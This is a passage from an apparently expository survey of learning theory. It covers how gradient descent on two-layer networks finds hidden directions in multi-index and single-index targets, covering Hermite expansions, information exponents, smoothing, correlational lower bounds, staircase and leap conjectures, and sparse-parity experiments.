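Because the network initially outputs 0, the population gradient for neuron j has only the term that involves the labels. For the loss (f(x) − y)² it is

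−2a_j E[f*(x) x 1(w_j·x ≥ 0)],

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The d entries of this vector are correlational queries.

To see what they reveal, take w to be a unit vector and write z = w·x. The step function has the Hermite expansion

1(z ≥ 0) = 1/2 + z/√(2π) − (z³ − 3z)/(6√(2π)) + …

The constant 1/2 contributes half of E[f*(x)x], which is zero once the linear part is gone. The next term contributes

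E[f*(x) x (w·x)]/√(2π) = E[f*(x) x xᵀ] w/√(2π).

For Gaussian inputs, integration by parts replaces multiplication by x_i with differentiation: E[x_i F(x)] = E[∂F/∂x_i]. Applying this rule twice shows that E[f*(x)x_ix_j] equals the average second derivative of f* with respect to x_i and x_j, plus E[f*(x)] if i = j. The mean is also zero after the first stage. The matrix E[f*(x)xxᵀ] is therefore H, the average Hessian of the target, and

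E[f*(x) x 1(w·x ≥ 0)] = Hw/√(2π) + smaller terms.

The target changes only along the hidden directions, so H sends every vector into the hidden subspace. For any initial weight w, the leading term of its gradient therefore lies in that subspace. For the target h_2(u·x), H = √2 uuᵀ, so Hw = √2(u·w)u. After one step, every neuron points along u or −u, apart from small errors.

The smaller terms form a series in powers of 1/√d. A random unit vector w has an overlap of about 1/√d with any hidden direction, so Hw has length of order 1/√d. The cubic term of the step function contributes −(w·Hw)w/(2√(2π)), which points along the old weight and has length of order 1/d. The cubic term also contributes the fourth derivatives of f* multiplied by three copies of w, which is of order d^(−3/2). When d = 10,000, the three sizes are about 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. A learning rate of about √d scales the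 useful term, Hw, to a length of about 1.

The expansion also explains why the algorithm removes the linear part first. Otherwise, the vector E[f*(x)x]/2, which has constant length and is the same for every neuron up to sign, would dominate the gradient. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that, for this reason, one step on about d examples can find only a single direction, even if the target depends on several.

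### Where d² comes from

Training uses the gradient averaged over n examples instead of the population gradient. Each of its d entries has a sampling error of about 1/√n, so the error vector has a length of about √(d/n). Hw has a length of about 1/√d, so it is larger than the error only when n exceeds d². With d = 1,000, Hw has a length of about 0.03, while the error has a length of about 0.1 with 100,000 examples and 0.01 with ten million.

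The term with k derivatives of f* has size d^(−(k−1)/2), so by the same comparison, detecting it in a single gradient takes about d^k examples. Higher derivatives also contain information about the hidden directions, but extracting it takes more data.

When the number of examples n is between d and d², the gradient contains information about the hidden directions but is not yet usable. Its component along a hidden direction is about 1/√d, which exceeds the error of 1/√n in that direction. But the combined error in the d − r irrelevant directions is larger than this signal, so each neuron still responds mostly to noise.

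### From directions to a fitted polynomial

The first-layer weights are now close to random multiples of Hw. They span the whole hidden subspace only if H has rank r, meaning that the quadratic part of the target involves every hidden direction. This is the paper's central assumption. The target h_2(x₁) + h_3(x₂) violates it because the second derivative of h_3 is proportional to x₂ and averages to zero, so H has rank 1. All the neurons' weights then turn towards x₁, and the network misses the target's dependence on x₂.

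The neurons need new biases because they have become too similar. If they all point along u or −u and have zero bias, each computes a multiple of max(0, u·x) or max(0, −u·x), and no combination of these two functions can fit a general polynomial. Random biases place the kinks at different points along u, and sums of many such functions can approximate any polynomial over the range where the inputs usually fall.

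Fitting the output weights is then a random-features problem again, but in r dimensions instead of d, so it takes about r^p examples rather than about d^p. The loss is convex in the output weights, so gradient descent with suitable weight decay approaches the best solution of limited size.

The resulting theorem requires n to be at least about κ²d²r, where κ measures how weakly H responds to the weakest hidden direction. The average absolute error, beyond that due to label noise, is then at most about

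√(d r^p κ^(2p)/n) + √(r^p κ^(2p)/m) + n^(−1/4),

up to logarithmic factors. If κ is of order 1, about d²r + dr^p examples and a width of about r^p are enough. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, this is roughly two million examples, compared with d^p = 10¹² for a kernel method, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising p to 8 adds only 240,000 to the network's total but raises the figure for kernels to 10²⁴.

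The factor d in dr^p appears because both layers train on the same examples, which makes the learned features depend on the data used to fit the output. With fresh examples for the output layer, the requirement drops to d²r + r^p. Damian and colleagues think a more careful proof could remove the factor without fresh data. The factor r^p is close to optimal, because even a learner given the hidden subspace needs that many examples to learn an arbitrary polynomial on it.

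According to Dandi and colleagues, a kernel method learns the target one polynomial degree at a time, in all directions at once, as it receives more data. A network that has found a direction can instead learn the target's dependence on it at every degree. The features in this account are still simple, because each is a projection of the input onto a line. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) later showed that networks with one more layer can learn richer features.

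Unlike ordinary training, this procedure takes one very large step on the first layer, freezes the resulting weights and redraws the biases. Damian and colleagues left open the case in which both layers train together, because the dependence between the layers is hard to control. However, neither the initial weights nor the inputs contain information about the task. Daniely and Malach had earlier shown that gradient descent can learn parities, but only for an input distribution that pushed the gradient towards the relevant bits.

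### Reusing the directions for another task

The same analysis covers transfer learning, where training on one task helps with another. Suppose the first layer has been trained on about d²r examples of f*, and a second target depends on the same hidden subspace. Retraining only the output layer then takes about r^p examples of the new target, regardless of d. With r = 2 and p = 4, r^p is 16, though the theorem's constants and logarithms make the actual requirement larger.

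The new target doesn't have to satisfy the rank condition. For instance, the average Hessian of h_3(u·x) is zero, so the one-step method could not find u from this target alone with d² examples. But if training on a different target has already found u, only the one-dimensional function h_3 remains to be learned. Kernel methods can't benefit in this way because training on the first task doesn't change their features. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2024) later extended this work to pretraining on many tasks at once, which is closer to common practice.

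### Experiments in ten dimensions

Damian and colleagues tested the theory with d = 10 and the target

f*(x) = h_2(x₁)/√2 + h_4(x₁)/√2.

Half of the target's variance is in the quadratic part and half is in the fourth-degree part. Predicting 0 gives an excess squared error of 1, and fitting only the quadratic part perfectly gives 0.5. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi compared their algorithm with random features and the neural tangent kernel at widths of 100 and 1,000, with label noise of variance 1. For each sample size, they tuned the weight decay on 100,000 separate examples, measured the error on another 100,000, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

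The one-step algorithm reached almost zero excess error, even at width 100. Its error dropped sharply from 1 without levelling off at 0.5, as expected if the quadratic part reveals the direction and the network then learns both parts together. The other two methods fitted only the quadratic part, and their error levelled off near 0.5.

The comparison with random features is less informative than it looks, because width alone could explain their failure. Ghorbani and colleagues also proved that random features need about d^p neurons to fit the degree-p part of a target, even with unlimited data. For d = 10 and p = 4 that is 10,000 neurons, ten times the larger width in the experiment. The neural tangent kernel is a better test of the effect of sample size because it has d times as many parameters at the same width, or 10,000 at width 1,000. But the sample sizes at that width went up to 10,000,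 which is d^p, so the theory did not predict that the kernel would learn the fourth-degree part.

In the transfer experiment, the network first trained on n examples of a target with a quadratic part, then refitted its output layer on N examples of h_3(u·x). With n = 1 or 10, it did no better than a trivial prediction until N reached about d³ = 1,000, the number a kernel method would need. With n ≥ d² = 100, a few new examples were enough to beat the trivial prediction, and the error fell rapidly as N grew. This agrees with the theorem, although d = 10 is too small to reliably distinguish a power of d from a constant or a logarithm.

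### Targets with no quadratic part

The upper bound shows that a full-rank Hessian is sufficient. To show that a condition of this kind is needed, Damian and colleagues used the polynomials h_p(u·x), where u can be any of a large set of directions. Each polynomial depends only on the hidden direction u, but its average Hessian is zero when p is above 2.

The construction relies on there being many nearly perpendicular directions in high dimension. At most d nonzero vectors can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly so. For any ε, there are at least ½exp(cε²d) unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are all at most ε, where c is a constant. The proof draws vectors at random and shows that large overlaps are very unlikely. Equivalently, there are M directions with overlaps of at most about √((log M)/d).

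The identity E[h_p(u·x)h_p(v·x)] = (u·v)^p turns nearly perpendicular directions into nearly uncorrelated targets. The M functions h_p(u·x) have pairwise correlations of at most about (log M/d)^(p/2). By the counting lemma, a learner that makes q correlational queries and identifies the target must use a tolerance satisfying

τ² ≤ (log M/d)^(p/2) + 2q/M.

The size of the class is free to choose. Taking M = 2q·d^(p/2) makes the last term d^(−p/2), while log M is only a constant multiple of log(qd). Up to constants, this gives

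τ² ≤ (log(qd)/d)^(p/2).

So τ can be at most about d^(−p/4), up to logarithms, and the τ ≈ 1/√n heuristic gives a sample size of about d^(p/2). Like the lemma, the theorem applies to learners that must output a member of the class.

Damian and colleagues prove the bound on τ for every correlational learner. They acknowledge that they rely on the heuristic, rather than a proof, to conclude that gradient descent on any polynomial-size network, trained for polynomially many steps, needs d^(p/2) examples. Later work showed that ordinary networks can learn such targets with much less data by reusing examples.

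A quadratic part can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. The target h_p(u·x) + h_2(u·x), suitably scaled, satisfies the rank condition, so about d² examples are enough. For h_p(u·x) alone, the heuristic lower bound is about d^(p/2) examples. With d = 1,000 and p = 10, these are 10⁶ and 10¹⁵ examples. The two expressions are equal at p = 4, so the lower bound shows a benefit only from degree five upwards.

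### Why more queries hardly help

The counting lemma gives a tradeoff between queries and examples for parities, but that tradeoff almost disappears for hidden directions. The table evaluates the bound for h_4(u·x) in 1,000 dimensions, with natural logarithms and the unspecified constant set to 1. It also includes the earlier section's parities of 6 bits among 100 for comparison. The heuristic converts tolerances to examples in both cases.

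| Queries q | Examples, h_4(u·x) with d = 1,000 | Examples, six-bit parities with d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,200 | 596,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,300 | 596 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,300 | fewer than 1 |

The number of six-bit parities is fixed, so a learner with enough queries can test them all. Directions form a continuum, so the proof can use a larger class when the learner makes more queries. This increases the largest overlap only slightly, because the overlap grows with the logarithm of the class size. Making a million times more queries therefore reduces the required number of examples only by a factor of four. This makes the bound more relevant to neural networks than the one for parities, because training a large network involves a huge number of queries.

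At this size, though, the logarithms reduce the bound from d^(p/2), or a million examples, to a few thousand, which is not much more than d itself. The true constants in the proof may lower it further. Part of the reduction arises because the lemma uses the most strongly correlated pair in the class, whereas two typical targets of this kind have a correlation of only about 10⁻⁶. The exponent p/2 matters more in higher dimensions. For d = 1,000,000 and a billion queries, the same formula gives about 840 million examples.

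### The gap at degree two

For quadratic targets (p = 2), the lower bound corresponds to about d examples, but the one-step algorithm needs about d². Damian and colleagues noted this gap and identified d as the right figure for efficient algorithms in general, since a different method was already known to learn quadratic targets with few relevant directions from about d examples. Chen and Meka's 2020 algorithm learns polynomials of any fixed degree from a number of examples proportional to d, but it starts from a specially computed estimate of the directions and isn't a form of gradient descent. It remained unclear whether gradient descent from random weights could do as well.

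A better analysis of the same single step would not have closed the gap. Dandi and colleagues proved that if the lowest degree in the target's Hermite expansion is k, one step finds hidden directions with about d^k examples. With substantially fewer, only a vanishing fraction of each neuron's weight vector lies in the hidden subspace after the step. One step therefore needs about d² examples for quadratic targets and about d^p for h_p(u·x), the square of what the correlational bound requires.

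Taking more steps closes the gap. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first layer trains for T steps on the same n examples. While the weights and the network's output remain small, each step approximately multiplies every weight vector by the same fixed matrix. For the squared loss, this matrix is the sample average of y·xxᵀ, and its population version is the average Hessian H if the labels have mean zero. Repeating this multiplication is power iteration, a standard way to find leading eigenvectors, and it strengthens the hidden directions relative to the noise.

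Suppose the largest eigenvalue of H is 1 and the smallest nonzero one is 1/κ. (This κ is a ratio of eigenvalues, unlike the one above.) After T steps, the component of a neuron along the weakest hidden direction is about κ^(−T)/√d times its initial length. Each step multiplies the noise by about √(d/n), so the noise is about (d/n)^(T/2) times the initial length. The signal is at least as large as the noise if

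n ≥ κ²d^(1+1/T).

With one gradient step on the first layer, the required sample size scales as d², in agreement with the 2022 result. It falls to d^1.5 with two steps and d^1.25 with four. But training the first layer for too long fails, because all the neurons align with the strongest hidden direction and lose the weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues find that the best number of steps grows like √(log d), which reduces the required sample size to d, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d.

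Their theorem still requires training the two layers separately, with a smooth activation that is flat at zero instead of a ReLU. In an experiment, they trained both layers of a four-neuron network with Adam, a variant of SGD, on a target proportional to x₁² + ½x₂². They measured the smallest exponent s for which d^s examples were enough to reach a given test error. The exponent fell towards 1 as d increased, so the improvement over d² does not seem to depend on the artificial training schedule.

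## The gap between online SGD and the correlational bound, 2021 to 2023

For the target h_p(u·x), one gradient step needs about d^p examples, while the correlational lower bound corresponds to only d^(p/2). Online SGD takes many small steps instead of one large one, which reduces the number of examples to about d^(p-1). For p of 3 or more, this is still far above the bound. In 2023, a modified version of SGD needed fewer examples, which showed that the gap was due to the inefficiency of online SGD and not to a weak bound.

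### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, which a journal published in 2021, studied a very simple learner for the single-index model y = g(u·x). The learner knows the link function g and trains one neuron, g(w·x), so it only has to find the direction u. It runs online SGD and rescales w to length 1 after every step. A single number then measures its progress, the alignment m = u·w. (In this section m is not the width.)

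For noiseless labels, the Hermite identity turns the population squared loss into

2 Σ_j α_j²(1 − m^j),

where α_j is the coefficient of h_j in g. Near m = 0, the lowest power of m dominates the way the loss changes. Its degree is the information exponent ℓ*, the lowest degree of at least 1 with a nonzero Hermite coefficient.

The linear function, the ReLU and the sigmoid all have ℓ* = 1, while x² and |x| have ℓ* = 2. Small changes to g can alter ℓ*. For example, x³ has ℓ* = 1 because it correlates with x, but subtracting 3x removes that correlation and raises ℓ* to 3.

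The neuron's own nonlinearity matters too. If its Hermite coefficients are β_j, the loss depends on m through the products α_jβ_j m^j. A linear neuron therefore gets no signal from the target x² − 1. If the first nonzero product is negative, SGD pushes m back towards zero.

### How long the search takes

At a random start, m is about 1/√d in size. The results assume that it is positive, which is true half the time. (When ℓ* is odd, a neuron that starts with negative m drifts towards zero.)

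The slope of the loss along u is proportional to m^(ℓ*−1). With d = 1,000 and ℓ* = 4, m starts at about 0.03, so the slope starts at about 3 × 10⁻⁵, ignoring constants. The gradient on a single example has a random component of size about 1 along u. Averaging that component down to the size of the slope takes about (3 × 10⁻⁵)⁻², or a billion, examples. For general d and ℓ*, the same calculation gives about d^(ℓ*−1) examples.

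A slightly longer calculation includes the learning rate η and also covers ℓ* = 1 and 2. It follows the derivation in Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*. The gradient on one example has length about √d and is perpendicular to w. A step therefore lengthens w by a factor of about 1 + η²d/2, and rescaling shrinks m by the same factor. On average, one step changes m by

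ηm^(ℓ*−1) − ½η²d·m.

The best learning rate is m^(ℓ*−2)/d, which gives a gain of m^(2ℓ*−3)/(2d). Doubling m then takes about 2d·m^(4−2ℓ*) steps.

- For ℓ* = 1, this is 2d·m², so the early doublings are quick and the last ones take about d steps.
- For ℓ* = 2, every doubling takes 2d steps. Growing from 1/√d to a constant takes about ½ log₂ d doublings, so the total is of order d log d.
- For ℓ* ≥ 3, the first doubling takes about 2d^(ℓ*−1) steps and dominates the total. With ℓ* = 4, each doubling is 16 times faster than the one before, so the first accounts for about 94% of the search.

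Random errors also move m. At the best initial learning rate, d^(−ℓ*/2), the error in each step shifts m by about that much. Over d^(ℓ*−1) steps, these random shifts add up to about 1/√d, the same size as the initial alignment. With much larger steps, the errors would dominate. They push w equally in all d directions, so w would wander around the sphere with its alignment still near 1/√d.

Ben Arous and colleagues formalized this picture with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Online SGD succeeds with slightly more than d examples when ℓ* = 1, d log² d when ℓ* = 2, and d^(ℓ*−1) log² d when ℓ* ≥ 3. With far fewer than d, d log d or d^(ℓ*−1) examples, respectively, the alignment stays close to zero throughout training.

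Once m reaches a constant size, the remaining descent takes about d more examples, whatever the link function. In simulations with g(x) = x³ − 3x and d = 3,000, runs from a random start received 90 million examples and used almost all of them in the search. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged within 1.5 million.

### A billion examples or a million

In 2023 Damian and colleagues extended the correlational bound from the polynomials h_p(u·x) to any link function with information exponent ℓ*. Under the heuristic, the extended bound corresponds to d^(ℓ*/2) examples. The table omits constants and includes logarithms only for online SGD at ℓ* = 2. Any learner needs about d examples, so the bound's column shows d where d^(ℓ*/2) is smaller.

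| ℓ* | Example of g(x) | Online SGD | Correlational bound | Online SGD, d = 1,000 | Bound, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | d | d | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | x² | d log d | d | 6,900 | 1,000 |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | d² | d^1.5 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | x²exp(−x²) | d³ | d² | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | h_5(x) | d⁴ | d^2.5 | 10¹² | 32,000,000 |

SGD can't choose its queries freely, which gave some reason to think that the algorithm was responsible for the gap. Tensor PCA, a related problem, gave another reason, because gradient descent needed about d^(k−1) examples there while other efficient methods needed only d^(k/2).

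### Averaging the loss over a sphere

Damian and colleagues replaced the loss at w with its average over a sphere of surrounding weights. For each unit vector z perpendicular to w, they move to w + λz and rescale to length 1, then average the loss over all z. The averaging uses the same single example, so it takes more computation but no extra data. They use the correlation loss, 1 − y f(x), whose population gradient on the sphere has the same direction as that of the squared loss. After averaging, the label still only multiplies a function of x, so the method uses only correlational information.

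The case ℓ* = 4 shows why this helps. The displaced weights have alignment (m + λ z·u)/√(1 + λ²), where z·u is a random number of size about 1/√d, equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging the fourth power gives approximately

(m⁴ + 6λ²m²/d + 3λ⁴/d²)/(1 + λ²)².

The signal is the slope of this expression with respect to m, which is (4m³ + 12λ²m/d)/(1 + λ²)². Smoothing divides the original signal, 4m³, by about λ⁴, but it also adds a second term that, at m = 1/√d, is 3λ² times as large as the reduced original.

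The random part of the gradient shrinks by the full factor of λ⁴. For a given example, z·x is close to a standard Gaussian as z varies, so smoothing multiplies h_4(w·x) by about (1 + λ²)⁻², by the averaging step in the proof of the Hermite identity. The distribution of z·x is not exactly standard Gaussian because |x|² differs slightly from d, and the additional signal comes from this discrepancy. Once λ exceeds d^(1/4), most of the noise also comes from the discrepancy, so more smoothing gives no further improvement.

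The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves by about λ², and the number of examples needed falls by about λ⁴. For d = 1,000, the largest useful radius is about 5.6, and λ⁴ is 1,000. This reduces the billion examples to a million. For general ℓ* ≥ 3, the escape time is about

d^(ℓ*−1) λ^(4−2ℓ*),

which equals d^(ℓ*/2) at λ = d^(1/4).

Smoothing stops helping when m reaches λ/√d, because the original term in the signal dominates from then on. At the largest radius, this is m = d^(−1/4). The formula for unsmoothed SGD then gives 2d·m^(4−2ℓ*) = 2d^(ℓ*/2) steps for the next doubling of m, so the rest of the search takes no more steps than the smoothed part. Reaching a final loss of ε then takes about d/ε further examples without smoothing.

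Up to logarithms, the upper bound matches the sample size obtained by applying the heuristic to the correlational bound, so a better choice of hard targets could not raise the correlational bound substantially. Plain online SGD uses more samples than necessary because it relies on the slope at a single point, where the signal is weakest.

The experiments used the targets h_3, h_4 and h_5 in dimensions from 256 to 8,192, with λ = d^(1/4). The researchers started each run at m = 1/√d and counted the examples needed to reach m² = 0.5, over ten random seeds. The fitted power of d was close to ℓ*/2 for all three targets.

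### Tensor PCA and partial traces

The idea of smoothing came from tensor PCA, where the learner must recover a vector u from a k-dimensional array with d^k entries. The entry at position (i₁, …, i_k) is the product u_{i₁}⋯u_{i_k} plus random noise of size 1/√n. Single-index data with the target h_k(u·x) lead to a similar problem. If the learner averages the label times each degree-k Hermite polynomial of the inputs, the averages form an array of these products with errors of about 1/√n. The errors are independent in tensor PCA but not here, so the correspondence is only a heuristic.

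The partial-trace method adds up entries in which two indices are equal. For k = 3, it computes Σ_i T_iij for each j. The signal adds up to u_j because the squares of the u_i sum to 1. The d noise terms partly cancel and add up to only about √(d/n). In terms of the original data, this amounts to averaging

y(|x|² − d − 2)x,

whose population value is exactly √6·u for the target h_3(u·x). Each coordinate is a correlational query.

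The error vector has length about d/√n, so about d² examples give a good estimate of u. With only d^1.5 examples, the estimate's alignment with u is about d^(−1/4), which is enough for online SGD to recover u with about d^1.5 more. For k = 4, the same sum leaves a matrix with signal uuᵀ, and its leading eigenvector recovers u from about d² examples. As λ grows without limit, gradient descent on the smoothed loss converges to these partial-trace estimates.

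### Whether SGD can smooth its own loss

In ordinary training, minibatch noise scatters the weights around a central point over short periods, so their long-run motion may follow the gradient of a smoothed loss. Damian and colleagues therefore conjectured that minibatch SGD on a fixed sample could learn from d^(ℓ*/2) examples without explicit smoothing, given a suitable learning rate and batch size.

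Wei, Damian and Lee (2026), in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, proved this for Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent. The noise here is so strong that the weights never leave the region where m is about 1/√d, but their average over time still points towards u when ℓ* is odd. When ℓ* is even, the average of w contains no information about u, but the leading eigenvector of the average of wwᵀ gives the direction. The method takes about d^⌈ℓ*/2⌉ examples. For odd ℓ*, running online SGD from a rougher average can reduce this to about d^(ℓ*/2).

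This is consistent with the theorem that the alignment stays small, because the estimate comes from the whole path rather than any single point on it. Wei and colleagues obtained the same behaviour in simulations with d = 100, using SGD on single examples with no added noise. They could not prove this case, which remains a conjecture, because the noise of SGD depends on the data and does not spread the weights evenly over the sphere.

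### Staircases and leaps

When a target depends on several directions or bits, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three hidden bits among d fair ±1 bits:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ and z₁z₂z₃.

A kernel method needs about d³ examples to learn either target. For a network, the term z₁ in the first target gives a signal of constant size on the first bit. Once a neuron has a large weight on that bit, its response depends on z₁, so the term z₁z₂ gives a signal of constant size on the second bit. The third bit follows in the same way. When the target is z₁z₂z₃ alone, the signal on each bit is proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other two. That product starts at about 1/d, so averaging out the noise takes about d² examples.

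A target has the merged-staircase property if its monomials can be put in an order where each one adds at most one new bit. The sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property because each of the first four terms adds one bit and the last adds none. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two new bits at once in any order.

The 2022 paper proves that this property is necessary for a two-layer network to learn a fixed target from a number of examples proportional to d. The network is in the mean-field regime, where its output is an average over many neurons and their weights move substantially. As d grows, the initial weights on the relevant bits shrink to zero, and training approaches a simpler process that does not depend on d. This process never brings the error to zero if the target lacks the property. The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients,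 with some symmetric targets as exceptions.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) then measured how far a target departs from a staircase. A target's leap is the largest number of new bits that any monomial adds, when the monomials are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ has leap 4, since the last term adds four bits. With Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the bits, and each new coordinate counts as many times as its degree. The leap of h_k(z₁) is therefore k, the same as its information exponent.

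The 2023 paper conjectures that fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric random initial weights need about d^(Leap−1) steps of online SGD, or about d if the leap is 1. The conjecture again excludes a negligible set of coefficients. Learning the product z₁z₂⋯z₆ alone would take about d⁵ examples, or 10¹⁰ for d = 100. Adding the term z₁z₂z₃ to the target would reduce this to about d², or 10,000, and a full staircase would need about d.

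For Boolean inputs, the correlational bound grows as d^Leap. This matches the conjectured running time of SGD, which takes d^(Leap−1) steps with about d operations per neuron in each. For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues could prove a bound of only d^(Leap/2), which leaves the same gap as in single-index models. They conjectured that training repeatedly on the same examples would reduce the required sample size to d^(Leap/2).

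Their experiments support the idea that SGD learns one leap at a time. They trained 300 sigmoid neurons on 100 bits, with both layers learning together at a constant learning rate. The target was

z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄.

The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned a new group of bits. The network learned z₁ in roughly d steps, the next two terms in about d³ steps each, and the last in about d⁴, as expected from their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. In five-layer networks, the flat periods became more pronounced as the dimension rose from 50 to 400.

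### How closely the theorems describe ordinary SGD

Most of the proofs alter SGD in some way. The table lists the main restrictions.

| Result | Trained model | Weights | Steps and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues | one neuron with the target's link function | length 1 after every step | at most about d^(−ℓ*/2) for the lower bound with ℓ* ≥ 3 |
| Damian and colleagues, 2023 | the same neuron, with a smoothed loss | length 1 after every step | smoothing first, then a decaying learning rate |
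| Abbe and colleagues, 2022 | wide two-layer network | no fixed length | small steps or minibatches of order d; one layer at a time for general staircases |
| Abbe and colleagues, 2023 | two-layer network | projection after every step | about d^(−Leap/2), one layer at a time |
| Braun and colleagues, 2025 | one ReLU neuron | free | about d^(−ℓ*/2) |

The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues depends on the limit on step size. If they allow steps of order 1/d, their argument rules out success only below d^(ℓ*/2) examples, which matches the correlational bound. Larger steps might therefore have closed the gap without smoothing. Barzilai and Shamir excluded this in 2026 for a broad class of networks trained by unmodified SGD (discussed in a later section).

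*Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Ha and Imaizumi, 2025) removes the fixed-length constraint on w from the upper bounds. It recovers the rate of d^(ℓ*−1) for a ReLU neuron trained by ordinary online SGD on standard Gaussian inputs. The length of w changes during training, but it stays within a constant factor of its initial value until the alignment is substantial. Training does not require knowing the link function, but the proof assumes a positive initial alignment and a condition on the signs of the Hermite coefficients. That condition excludes odd exponents above 1, because a ReLU without a bias has no Hermite components of those degrees.

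Dropping the fixed length helps when some input directions vary more than others. Earlier work had shown that spherical SGD can fail on such data unless it receives an estimate of the covariance matrix. Braun and colleagues proved that ordinary SGD adapts to such data without this estimate, and that an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than d, replaces d in the sample size.

This proof still uses tiny steps. Other recent analyses still fix the length of the weights, including *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025), which studies how the learning rate affects the number of examples needed.

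The proof for leaps larger than 1 has the most restrictions. It covers only Gaussian inputs and targets that are sums of nested products, with the hidden directions along coordinate axes. The first layer trains alone, so the network can't yet fit the terms it has found, and its weights would keep growing without the projection. When both layers train together, as in the experiments, the error falls soon after the network finds each term, and the growth stops by itself. Abbe and colleagues could not analyse that case, so the evidence for the conjecture about ordinary joint training comes from the experiments and the proofs for these special targets.

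## Sparse parities as a test of the theory, 2022 to 2026

A k-sparse parity on d bits has leap k, so the leap conjecture predicts that online SGD can learn it from about d^(k−1) examples. The counting argument also gives an SQ bound for this problem, with explicit constants. Sparse parities are therefore a convenient test of whether ordinary networks behave as the theory predicts. The task is feasible when the hidden subset is small, but the 2017 experiment that failed at around 30 bits allowed subsets of any size.

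### Training on short inputs

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 types of network on parities with d = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. They used two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine activations, and networks that multiply k weighted sums together. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024, and every step used fresh examples. They also varied the loss and the distribution of the initial weights. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates. Small transformers trained with Adam also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

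Training time grew roughly as d^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the architecture. Neither the networks nor their initial weights were biased toward small subsets, yet smaller subsets took far less time to learn. The exponent was larger in tests on longer inputs, so the near-optimal scaling holds only for small problems.

At these sizes, the SQ bound rules out very little. For d = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 subsets. With a batch of 32 and the τ ≈ 1/√n heuristic, the counting lemma requires about 430 queries, and a network with 100 neurons makes more than 3,000 in its first step. The experiments therefore test how the cost grows with d and k, but not the bound's numerical value.

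The networks also learned when the researchers flipped a constant fraction of the labels. Gaussian elimination fails under such noise, so SGD was probably not carrying out a similar calculation here, although it does in the synthetic universal network.

### Progress behind a flat loss

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly dropped to zero. Two findings suggest that training was not a random search for the right subset, although a random search would produce the same curve. Random search sometimes succeeds early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that shared their initial weights but received different examples also took similar amounts of time.

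Their explanation is a small signal in the gradient. Take one ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1. With a loss of −y f(x), the gradient for weight i is, apart from its sign, the average of

y x_i · 1(x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0).

y x_i is a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is in the hidden subset, because the bit cancels from the label, and a product of k + 1 bits otherwise. The last factor is 1 when most of the bits are positive, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with a product of fewer bits.

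For d = 101 and k = 4, the gradient has size 0.0004 for the four relevant weights and 0.000012 for the others. An average over n examples has an error of about 0.7/√n, which falls to 0.0004 at about three million examples, a small multiple of d³. In general the two sizes differ by about d^(−(k−1)/2), so about d^(k−1) examples are enough to identify the subset from the first gradient. (This calculation is for even k and odd d. For odd k the neuron needs a bias.)

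The multiplying network shows why this signal can grow with little change in accuracy. Suppose the network multiplies four weighted sums, each over its own block of 100 inputs with one relevant bit, and all weights start at 1. The population gradient is zero for each irrelevant weight and equals the product of the other three relevant weights for each relevant one, so all four relevant weights share a value v that grows at rate v³. After 89% of the training time, v has reached 3, but accuracy is only 50.2% because the other 99 inputs in each block typically sum to about 10 in magnitude. After 99% of the time, v is 10 and accuracy is 61%, and accuracy then rises to 100% in the last 1%.

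Barak and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary networks. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing, and it grew differently than it did with random labels.

Their theorem for ReLU networks covers only part of this behaviour. It requires initial weights of ±1, an even k and batches of about d^k examples, which are large enough to reveal the subset in a single step. The experiments succeeded even with a batch size of 1. In exact calculations for 15 bits, uniform and Gaussian initial weights often gave a signal of similar strength, but a proof for those cases is missing.

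### Trading width for data

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, added the probability of success to the tradeoff between queries and examples. In their version of the SQ bound, a network has P parameters and trains for T steps, with an adversarial error of up to τ in each gradient entry. For at least one k-bit parity, the probability that training depends on the target at all is then at most

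2PT / (τ² · number of subsets).

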